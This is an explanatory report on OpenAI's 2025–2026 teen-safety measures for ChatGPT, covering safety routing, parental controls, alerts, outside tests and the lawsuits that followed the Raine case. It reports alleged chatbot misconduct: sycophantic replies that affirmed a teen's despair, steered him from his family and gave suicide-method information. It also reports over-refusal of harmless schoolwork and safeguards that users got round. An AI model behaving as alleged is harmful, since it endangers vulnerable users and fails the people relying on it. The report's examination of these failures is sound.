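# OpenAI's teen protections and parental controls for ChatGPT, September 2025

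## The Raine lawsuit, the Senate hearing and what OpenAI announced

In September 2025 OpenAI announced three changes to how ChatGPT treats teenagers and people in distress. It would pass conversations that showed "acute distress", meaning signs that a user may be in immediate danger, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It would let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, set limits and receive alerts. It would also build a system that uses account data and behaviour to predict which users are under 18. The first announcement came a week after the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his death, and another came on the day his father testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

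### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine was a high-school student in Orange County, California. He played basketball, read avidly and was considering a career in medicine, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the family's two legal teams. He started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Courthouse News, in *'Suicide coach'* (2025), called it the first known wrongful-death suit against the company.

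The family's allegations draw on Adam's chat logs but are not court findings. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), the parents allege that ChatGPT turned within months from a homework helper into their son's closest confidant. They allege that its replies affirmed his despair, steered him away from his family, gave him information about methods of suicide and went along with his plans up to the night he died. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. They say it fostered psychological dependence through a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user). They also accuse Altman of rushing the launch past the company's own safety checks to beat competitors.

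The complaint's allegations about detection bear most on OpenAI's later changes. The family alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). ChatGPT's stored memory included the fact that Adam was 16. Yet the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. If those figures are right, OpenAI's classifier could miss the most serious item in a long record, and no person intervened after hundreds of correct warnings, a failure that a better classifier would not fix.

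The parents want damages, and they also want the court to order OpenAI to do eight things:

- verify the age of ChatGPT's users
- require parental consent and provide parental controls for minors
- end a conversation automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up
- report to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts
- build in refusals, which users cannot get round, for questions about methods
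- display prominent warnings about psychological dependency
- stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor

On 22 October 2025 the family filed a more specific version of the lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*. They allege that OpenAI once instructed ChatGPT to refuse outright when a user asked about self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, they say, the company replaced this rule with instructions to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". They also say that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't by itself show that the February change caused the increase, since according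 to the family the conversations had already turned to methods by January.

### OpenAI's first two posts

On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which does not name Adam Raine and refers only to "recent heartbreaking cases". The company described its existing safeguards. It said that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to steer people towards help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. It also said that classifiers, programs that sort text or images by type, blocked replies that broke the rules, with stronger protections for minors.

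OpenAI then admitted that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that over a long one "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the rules. It also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of what they were checking and let through content they should have blocked.

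This was a significant concession that day because the Raines' lawyers were arguing that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely on single, isolated prompts. OpenAI did not accept that charge, and its general statement about long chats did not show what happened in Adam's. But OpenAI had confirmed that the kind of failure the family described was real and that the company knew about it.

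A week later, on 2 September, OpenAI put dates on some of its plans. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) is the source of what people came to call the 120-day plan. The company had four aims:

- to reach more people in crisis, including people with forms of distress other than suicidal thoughts
- to make emergency services and expert help easier to reach
- to connect users with trusted contacts
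- to strengthen protections for teens

OpenAI promised to introduce parental controls "within the next month" and to route distressed conversations to reasoning models "soon". It said it would take advice from a council on well-being and a network of more than 250 physicians, but would remain accountable for its own choices. It also committed to "a focused effort" to launch as many of its other planned measures as possible before the end of the year. Counting from 2 September, the 120 days ended on 31 December 2025.

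The plan contained two near-term promises, and much of the rest was intention. OpenAI kept the two promises, at least in the sense that both features appeared by the end of September. On 27 October it also reported an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) credited work with more than 170 mental health experts for a 65–80% cut in replies that fell short of the company's own standard. The trusted-contact feature for adults took longer, and on 27 February 2026 OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) still described it as coming "soon".

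OpenAI's plan only partly matches what the Raines want a court to order. Both include parental controls, and OpenAI's alerts are a looser version of the reports to parents that the family seeks. The plan does not include the independent audits the family also wants. The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide, whereas OpenAI wants a more careful model to continue them.

### The Senate hearing

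On 16 September 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, chaired by Republican Josh Hawley, heard testimony from three parents and two experts. The official record is *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Most of the testimony was not about OpenAI. Two of the parents had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in the autumn of 2024: Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide, and a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, spent much of his time on Meta's assistant. Hawley had invited company representatives and pointed out that none were at the table.

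Matthew Raine, the witness on ChatGPT, told the senators that he and his wife had thought of it as a study tool and had no idea that Adam was suicidal. He asked OpenAI and Altman to guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or, if they could not, to withdraw GPT-4o at once. He also objected to OpenAI's plan of 2 September. "They've asked for 120 days to think about it," he said. "That's not enough." This was a little unfair, since OpenAI had promised parental controls within a month, but he was right that the post announcing the plan contained no guarantee.

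The other witnesses mostly wanted legislation. Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification before companies release AI products to children, and for families' right to sue in open court instead of going to private arbitration. Garcia urged Congress to make companies put safety and transparency ahead of profit. Torney wanted age checks, limits on AI companions for under-18s, legal liability for harm, and mandatory safety testing, with failures reported publicly. He also asked Congress to leave states free to write their own rules. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association called for privacy by default for minors and a ban on selling their data. He also wanted a ban on chatbots that pose as psychologists, and constant disclosure that the user is talking to a machine.

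Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, used the hearing to promote the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their systems cause. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents on chatbot policies from OpenAI and four other firms (Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

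OpenAI published two posts of its own on the day of the hearing. Altman wrote one of them himself, arguing that teen safety sometimes has to come before privacy and freedom. The main steps from there to late 2026 were these:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Published the 120-day plan, with parental controls and routing to reasoning models |
| 16 September 2025 | Published Altman's post on teen safety, freedom and privacy, and a second post on age prediction |
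| Late September 2025 | Began routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models |
| 29 September 2025 | Introduced parental controls |
| 20 January 2026 | Began rolling out age prediction |
| 18 August 2026 | Launched ChatGPT for Teens, a wider set of rules and settings for under-18 accounts, not a separate app |

### Too late, and for the wrong reasons?

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, responded to the 2 September post within a day. In a statement reported by Quartz, he accused OpenAI of offering "vague promises and public relations" instead of taking a dangerous product off the market. He said the company did not need a panel of experts to tell it that GPT-4o was dangerous, and that Altman should either declare ChatGPT safe or pull it. OpenAI had made a newer model, GPT-5, the default in August, and reported that it gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies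 than GPT-4o. The family replied in the October complaint that minors could still use GPT-4o.

The dates support the charge that OpenAI acted late. It released parental controls more than five months after Adam's death and nearly three years after it released ChatGPT, which teenagers took up for homework. The controls could have come sooner, since linking two accounts required no scientific advance.

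OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. A columnist for Psychiatric Times, in *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), welcomed the August post but doubted the company's sincerity, given its record of putting profit before safety. (OpenAI admitted that its safeguards sometimes fail, not that ChatGPT causes psychiatric harm, as the headline claims.) Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, was more generous. J, a consultant who used to run youth policy at Meta, thought that lawsuits and bad headlines had forced OpenAI to act, but praised the company for being unusually open about the trade-offs. J argued, as the title suggests, that teen safety work is becoming a basic condition of running an AI product. J also warned that a flat refusal can leave a teenager feeling dismissed, and that the teenager may then look for comfort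 somewhere riskier, which is an argument against part of what the Raines are asking for. J's examples were loneliness and flirtation, not suicide, so the warning applies only partly to the Raines' case.

On timing, OpenAI answered that the work "has already been underway". There is some evidence of this for distress detection. In an earlier post, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, said it was developing tools to detect distress, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. For parental controls, the only evidence is the company's statement that it began building family features "earlier this year". Both sides could be right, since OpenAI may have been working on the features for months and still released them in September because of what happened in August.

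### The litigation since

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). According to the filing, ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he consulted other sources and got round the safeguards by disguising the purpose of his questions, according to the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*.

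OpenAI said in a public statement the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the family had quoted selectively from the chats and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December the Raines had chosen to keep only selected parts of the transcripts sealed. In their October complaint, they had already called the death the foreseeable result of deliberate decisions and "not the result of misuse or chance".

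The 100 referrals to help support OpenAI's case less than they seem to, because the same transcript can also contain the replies the family describes. OpenAI described that pattern in its own August post. The harder questions for a court are what caused the death, given a history that began before ChatGPT, and whether a company should expect a distressed 16-year-old to try to get around its rules.

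On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine lawsuit with eleven other suits over ChatGPT so that one judge could manage them together, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The Raines opposed this and OpenAI supported it. The order paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate case over two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). By 1 December 2026, the California group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs, Charbel Habib of Rabieh, Lebanon, spoke to KQED about the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias (*Families Suing OpenAI Over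 Deaths*).

The state of Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman, on 1 June 2026. The opening paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so", and the first footnote cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, which were coordinated and share long passages. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) identified the main charge as deception. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and without taking adequate steps to find out who is a child.

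Adam Raine used ChatGPT before it had parental controls or age prediction, and his parents are suing partly over their absence. OpenAI had introduced both, along with routing, by June 2026, and had added ChatGPT for Teens by October. The states are therefore disputing what OpenAI says about safeguards it already has, and the eight October complaints include the objection that some of them are easy to get round.

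## Sending distressed conversations to reasoning models

OpenAI released what it calls safety routing a few days before parental controls, and it applies to adults as well as teenagers. When a classifier flags a message as involving a sensitive topic, ChatGPT sends that message to a different model, regardless of which model the user chose.

### How a message changes models

Safety routing built on the router that OpenAI had introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, which chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model according to the conversation. With safety routing, the classifier checks each message for signs of distress. If it finds them, the router sends the message to a model that OpenAI considers safer, which writes the reply. The switch lasts for that one message, and the user's chosen model answers the next one unless the classifier flags it too.

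OpenAI said in its plan of 2 September that it chose reasoning models because its tests showed that they follow its safety rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate. It trains these models by deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of the rules and reasons about how they apply before it answers.

Sending these conversations to a reasoning model could help with the weakness in long chats that OpenAI admitted in August, because a model that rechecks the rules before each answer should drift from them less. But if the classifier misses a message, the ordinary model still answers it. The Raines allege that Adam's last image scored 0%, and a router acting on that score would have left the image with GPT-4o.

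### A wider trigger than users expected

In its September plan, OpenAI gave "signs of acute distress" as an example of what would make ChatGPT switch to a reasoning model. Late that month, users noticed ChatGPT changing models on much milder messages. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing safety routing for "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that ChatGPT might send such messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 built for these topics, and that it would name the active model when asked.

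Turley presented this as something OpenAI had already mentioned. The wording of the September post partly supports him, since it referred to "some sensitive conversations" and gave acute distress only as an example. But people can be emotional without being in danger, and few readers of the first post would have expected the second description.

Paying adults were the angriest. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quoted one who complained of "silent overrides" and said the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users had found a model called gpt-5-chat-safety answering in place of the one they had picked, and that critics thought OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

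The most detailed evidence about the triggers is also weak. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, logged 48 exchanges along with technical data showing which model had answered. A plain request to condense the last reply stayed with GPT-5, but the same request went to the safety model when Lex added a word of praise and the name Lex had given the chatbot. The evidence, which Lex calls irrefutable, comes from one pseudonymous user with one invented persona, and Lex used another AI model to sort the data. The log supports the claim that harmless messages sometimes triggered a switch, but it doesn't show how often that happened to other users.

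Users were still angry when OpenAI took questions on Reddit about a later model, GPT-5.1. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them hostile, according to The Decoder. Users described being switched to another model after venting about work or playing out a fight in Dungeons & Dragons. Some neurodivergent users said they relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and found the changes disruptive. Many wanted paying customers to be able to disable the router. The Decoder noted that these commenters were unusually engaged and that most ChatGPT users never choose a model.

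An opt-out would be easy to add, but the people most likely to use it would include those most attached to GPT-4o, some of whom the router is meant to protect. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because OpenAI could have told users about each switch and still made it. By the time of the Reddit thread, some replies were labeled as having been retried by another model.

### What became of the router and of GPT-4o

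Less than a week after Turley's statement, OpenAI changed which model handled sensitive messages. On 3 October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model, unless the user had already picked a reasoning model. OpenAI had retrained Instant with advice from mental health experts, and said it now did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on these questions and answered faster. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an OpenAI policy paper from the same month, describes the same arrangement.

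On 2 September OpenAI argued that reasoning made a model safer, but a month later it set that argument aside without publishing the comparison between the two models. If the two models really are equal, users lost nothing by the change, and speed matters to someone in distress. Some messages may later have gone to a small reasoning model again, since the labels that users saw on Reddit named "5.1 thinking mini".

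It is unclear whether OpenAI still routes distressed messages to reasoning models in late 2026. Its release notes up to 28 May 2026 do not mention ending the practice. In a later forum thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a support reply confirmed that ChatGPT still limits access to some models automatically, but it cited "account activity" as the reason and did not mention distress.

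By May 2026 OpenAI was focusing on a different approach. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious risk, and does not mention the router. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time. They address a weakness of judging messages one by one, because a question can look ordinary without the context of what the same person wrote the day before. OpenAI reported that safe responses in hard suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell how many unsafe responses remain.

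OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but restored it within a day after paying users protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, five months after Matthew Raine had asked the company to withdraw it immediately. OpenAI said that its newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own substitutes. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

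### What OpenAI measured

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people. The estimate counts people who show signs of risk, whatever the cause, although The Decoder described them as "negatively affected by ChatGPT".

OpenAI also tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, using an automated grader to check the replies against its own guidelines. It reported that the new version complied 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI chose conversations on which its models tended to fail, so these rates don't measure compliance in everyday use.

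Clinicians judged a separate set of 630 responses and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across OpenAI's mental health tests, though, the clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. This disagreement is a reason to read the 91% as a measure of how closely the model follows OpenAI's rules, since experts would still dispute some of the answers that pass.

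These results provide little evidence about routing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of 15 August with the one of 3 October, so it tests retraining. It also uses a narrower measure, whether a reply contains anything OpenAI forbids. On hard prompts asking for self-harm instructions, the share of acceptable replies rose from about 81% to 89%. OpenAI also estimated a 65% drop in substandard responses on suicide and self-harm in real use. Routing could have contributed to that drop, because OpenAI credits it to the new model and "additional safeguards" without separating their effects. OpenAI set the standard and counted the failures itself, and it did not report whether anyone went on to get help.

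### Why most flags would be wrong

In a footnote to the October post, OpenAI warned that a system looking for something rare has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. To see how strong this effect is, suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 users (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These error rates are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its own.

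| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Show no signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct. The router works on messages, and OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With the same error rates, only about 4% of flagged messages would be real cases.

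So even a good classifier would mostly reroute people who were in no danger, and users who complained about this could be right even if the system was working properly. A stricter classifier would reroute fewer of them but miss more people in danger than the 150 in the table. Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer people seems tolerable for routing, because a false alarm means one reply from a model the user didn't choose. It is much harder to accept when the flag leads to a message to a parent.

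### What outside testers found

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT soon after the October update, along with Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Its researchers and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab posed as teenagers with 13 mental health conditions. For ChatGPT, they used teen accounts with parental controls. They found that all four chatbots had become much better at answering a single, explicit statement about suicide, but that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations where symptoms came out gradually. When a tester described an imagined relationship with a celebrity, ChatGPT missed the signs of psychosis and treated it as relationship trouble. Common Sense Media rated all four chatbots an unacceptable risk for mental health support.

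OpenAI had just reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. The two findings can both be true, because OpenAI's published test used requests for self-harm instructions, which a model can learn to refuse, while the psychiatrists tested whether a chatbot could put scattered hints together.

In a larger test in 2026, Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, more than 4,000 in all. It published the results in October as *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and scored the replies.

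| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teen to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the teen to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

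The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline mentions is harder to attribute to chance, and it varied widely by topic. On depression prompts, hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm prompts, they fell from 88% to 77%, though the share of replies with any resource stayed at 88%. Replies about substance use improved, from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them in the psychiatrists' view, and the institute worried that teenagers would stop reading such referrals.

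ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teen was safe or physically unwell. Afterwards, 13% did. The institute counted this as a loss because a clinician would ask such questions. In 2025 Common Sense Media had criticised chatbots for ending replies with questions that kept teenagers talking, and a company trying to remove those could easily remove safety checks too. However, the institute found that ChatGPT still invited users to carry on talking.

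The clinicians judged many of ChatGPT's later replies clinically sound and some better than those from July. In one sequence about an eating disorder, it refused to support food restriction or help hide the behaviour from a parent, recognised signs of physical danger, and repeatedly urged the teen to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. It generally did not help with self-harm or suicide. It was less steady when a tester who had described symptoms of psychosis claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult.

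The institute gave ChatGPT the lowest of its five grades, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18. For each of five severe harms, it requires a chatbot to give a resource in at least 95% of the cases that warrant one. ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis or mania. The rating also reflects other failures, including in parental alerts and age prediction. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. He was talking about alerts, friend-like behaviour and homework. In a crisis, the new version gave fewer hotlines than the old one and more advice to find an adult.

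It is less certain that ChatGPT for Teens caused the change. The institute tested in two successive periods, and acknowledged that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between them. It did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed, although OpenAI had done so for its clinicians. It also did not test the router directly, so its results can't show whether a poor reply came from the classifier missing a message or from a safer model answering badly.

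OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors before publication but disputes the result. A spokesperson told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). If anything, that funding would give it a reason to be lenient.

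OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing for under-18 users over the period of the study. That doesn't contradict the institute's finding, because the total can rise while the share of teenagers in crisis who see a hotline falls. More teenagers may be using ChatGPT, or it may be offering hotlines to people who don't need them. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the share of teenagers in crisis who see one.

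## Parental controls and alerts to parents

The parental controls that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2025 let parents manage settings on a teen's ChatGPT account and receive alerts. Both work only if the teen has agreed to link the account to a parent's.

### Linking an account and changing its settings

According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent sends the teen an invitation to link accounts, which the teen has to accept. Teens can also invite a parent. Consumer Reports pointed out that the parent needs a ChatGPT account too. One parent can link to several teens, but each teen can link to only one parent or guardian at a time.

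Linking accounts automatically turns on stricter content rules, which reduce graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn these rules off. The other settings at launch were optional. Parents could set quiet hours, when ChatGPT would not work. They could also turn off voice mode, memory and image generation, and stop OpenAI from training its models on their teen's chats.

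OpenAI has added more settings since. The table follows its help page as of late November 2026, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| Setting | What the parent controls | Default | Available since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | The stricter content rules | On | September 2025 |
| Model training | Whether OpenAI can train on the teen's chats | On | September 2025 |
| Memory | Whether ChatGPT uses saved details about the teen | On in most regions | September 2025 |
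| Voice mode | Whether the teen can talk to ChatGPT aloud | On | September 2025 |
| Image generation | Whether the teen can make and edit images | On | September 2025 |
| Quiet hours | When ChatGPT is unavailable | Off | September 2025 |
| Study mode | Whether new chats start with tutoring instead of answers | Off | July 2026 |
| Study hours | When new chats start in study mode | Off | August 2026 |
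| Network access and cloud browser | Whether some of ChatGPT's tools can go online | On | By summer 2026 |
| Health | Whether the teen can connect health data | On where available | By November 2026 |

A parent who links an account and changes no settings gets the content rules and the alerts, but very little else. The default for model training seems to have become less private. In the summer of 2026, an earlier OpenAI help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed training as off by default for linked teens.

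Parents cannot read their teen's chats or see when the teen is using ChatGPT, even after an alert. OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript.

Either the parent or the teen can end the link at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teen does. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) opens with this limit. The notice probably deters some teenagers, since a parent will want to know why they unlinked. But by the time it arrives, the alerts have stopped and the parent can no longer change the teen's settings. The settings also apply only to the linked account, so they have no effect on a second account that the parent doesn't know about.

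### How an alert reaches a parent

Software looks for signs that a teen may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it flags. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. The alert includes the type of concern and may include advice and support resources, but it does not quote the teen.

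At launch, OpenAI was still deciding when to involve the police or other emergency services, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and the company could not reach a parent.

Thirteen days earlier, Altman (2025) had promised in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm". This pledge was broader than the alerts, which reach only parents with linked accounts. It covered every teenager on ChatGPT and set a lower bar, because many people with suicidal thoughts are not in acute distress. On its help page in late November 2026, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves and mentions no case in which the company would do so.

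Some of this gap was unavoidable, because OpenAI can't write to parents whose contact details it doesn't have. Altman did mention parental controls as part of how the pledge would work, but he didn't say that parents had to link their account to their teen's. A parent who read his post and did nothing could reasonably have believed that OpenAI would get in touch.

The alerts have since expanded beyond self-harm. On 13 July 2026 OpenAI added a notice for parents when it bans a linked teen's account over violent activity. It said in an update to *Introducing parental controls* that these notices were meant to be narrow and would not cover fiction, gaming or general anger. It announced alerts about eating disorders alongside ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August and launched them on 10 September. By late November it was also starting to tell parents when ChatGPT ended a conversation or suspended an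 account over a serious concern about violence.

### Early verdicts

OpenAI's launch post included a friendly quotation from Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who called the controls "a good starting point for parents" but only one piece of the puzzle. On 23 October 2025, less than a month later, his organisation rated ChatGPT "High Risk". The two judgements are compatible, since the rating covered the whole product. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, recalled that Common Sense Media had found gaps after the controls came out. (Jenny Radesky is a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who advises the Youth AI Safety Institute.)

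Boyle (2025) reported on the website Movieguide that ChatGPT did not always notify parents about a troubling conversation and sometimes took up to 24 hours to do so. He also reported that it sometimes made images after a parent had disabled image generation. He did not say who had run these tests or how often, so they are weak evidence on their own. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, described its own trial with a simulated teen account and raised concerns about delayed enforcement, risky content and purchases made inside chats.

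In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, a University of Texas group (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) ran a more systematic test covering seven areas of risk: physical harm, pornography, privacy violations, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware. They drafted prompts with an AI model, had people enter them from a child's account, and checked the linked parent's inbox for alerts. Prompts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware produced no alerts. Prompts about physical harm produced the most, followed by pornography and some health questions, but even in these areas the alerts were intermittent.

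OpenAI had promised alerts only about self-harm, so the lack of alerts in four areas does not show a fault. The inconsistent alerts about physical harm are more worrying, though that category is broader than self-harm and no child-development specialist had checked whether the prompts sounded like real children.

Ersoz and colleagues also found that ChatGPT often refused harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical texts that quoted slurs, or how to avoid being hacked. Parents received no alerts about these refusals, so they had no way of knowing that the content rules might be too strict for their child's schoolwork. The researchers proposed sending parents short summaries of what ChatGPT had blocked. These summaries would help parents adjust the settings but would also reveal much more about what their teenager had been asking.

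### How bad a conversation has to get

The most direct test of the alerts was part of the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, gave them teenage ages and linked each one to a parent account before the first conversation. They then played one of four characters:

- a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, whose mother has died and whose father is abusive
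- a 13-year-old with depression and a history of self-harm
- a 17-year-old who restricts her food and has already spent time in residential treatment
- a 16-year-old who has been purging for a year and hiding it from her family

Each character disclosed the problem explicitly within the first few exchanges and gave more detail as the conversation continued. The testers ran every character for under five minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes and 45 minutes, and two of them for an hour. OpenAI aims to alert a parent within an hour, but no alert arrived in that time or later.

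The institute did receive four alerts about two other accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds, which it used for its wider set of mental health prompts.

| Accounts | How testers used them | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | One conversation of up to 60 minutes | 0 | |
| One account before ChatGPT for Teens | 990 prompts over several weeks | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
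| One account after the launch | 450 prompts | 2 | Within the hour, both times |

Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 792 of the 1,440 prompts on those two accounts called for a crisis resource. Dividing the four alerts by 792 would not give a fair detection rate, because the prompts covered conditions such as psychosis, for which OpenAI promises no alert, and a parent doesn't need a new alert for every prompt. Still, neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI did not repeat them when the testers went on discussing suicide and eating disorders.

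Experts who wrote to OpenAI around the launch said that the most life-threatening crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours, and that human contact in that period can prevent deaths, according to *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*. A warning delayed by three hours could still help, but one delayed by three days could easily be too late. The Youth AI Safety Institute noted that some mental health apps for teenagers had phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

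#### The dispute over linking

OpenAI's main objection was that the testers had started too soon. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press, it said the findings were inaccurate because "the bulk" of the testing might have finished before the controls were fully active.

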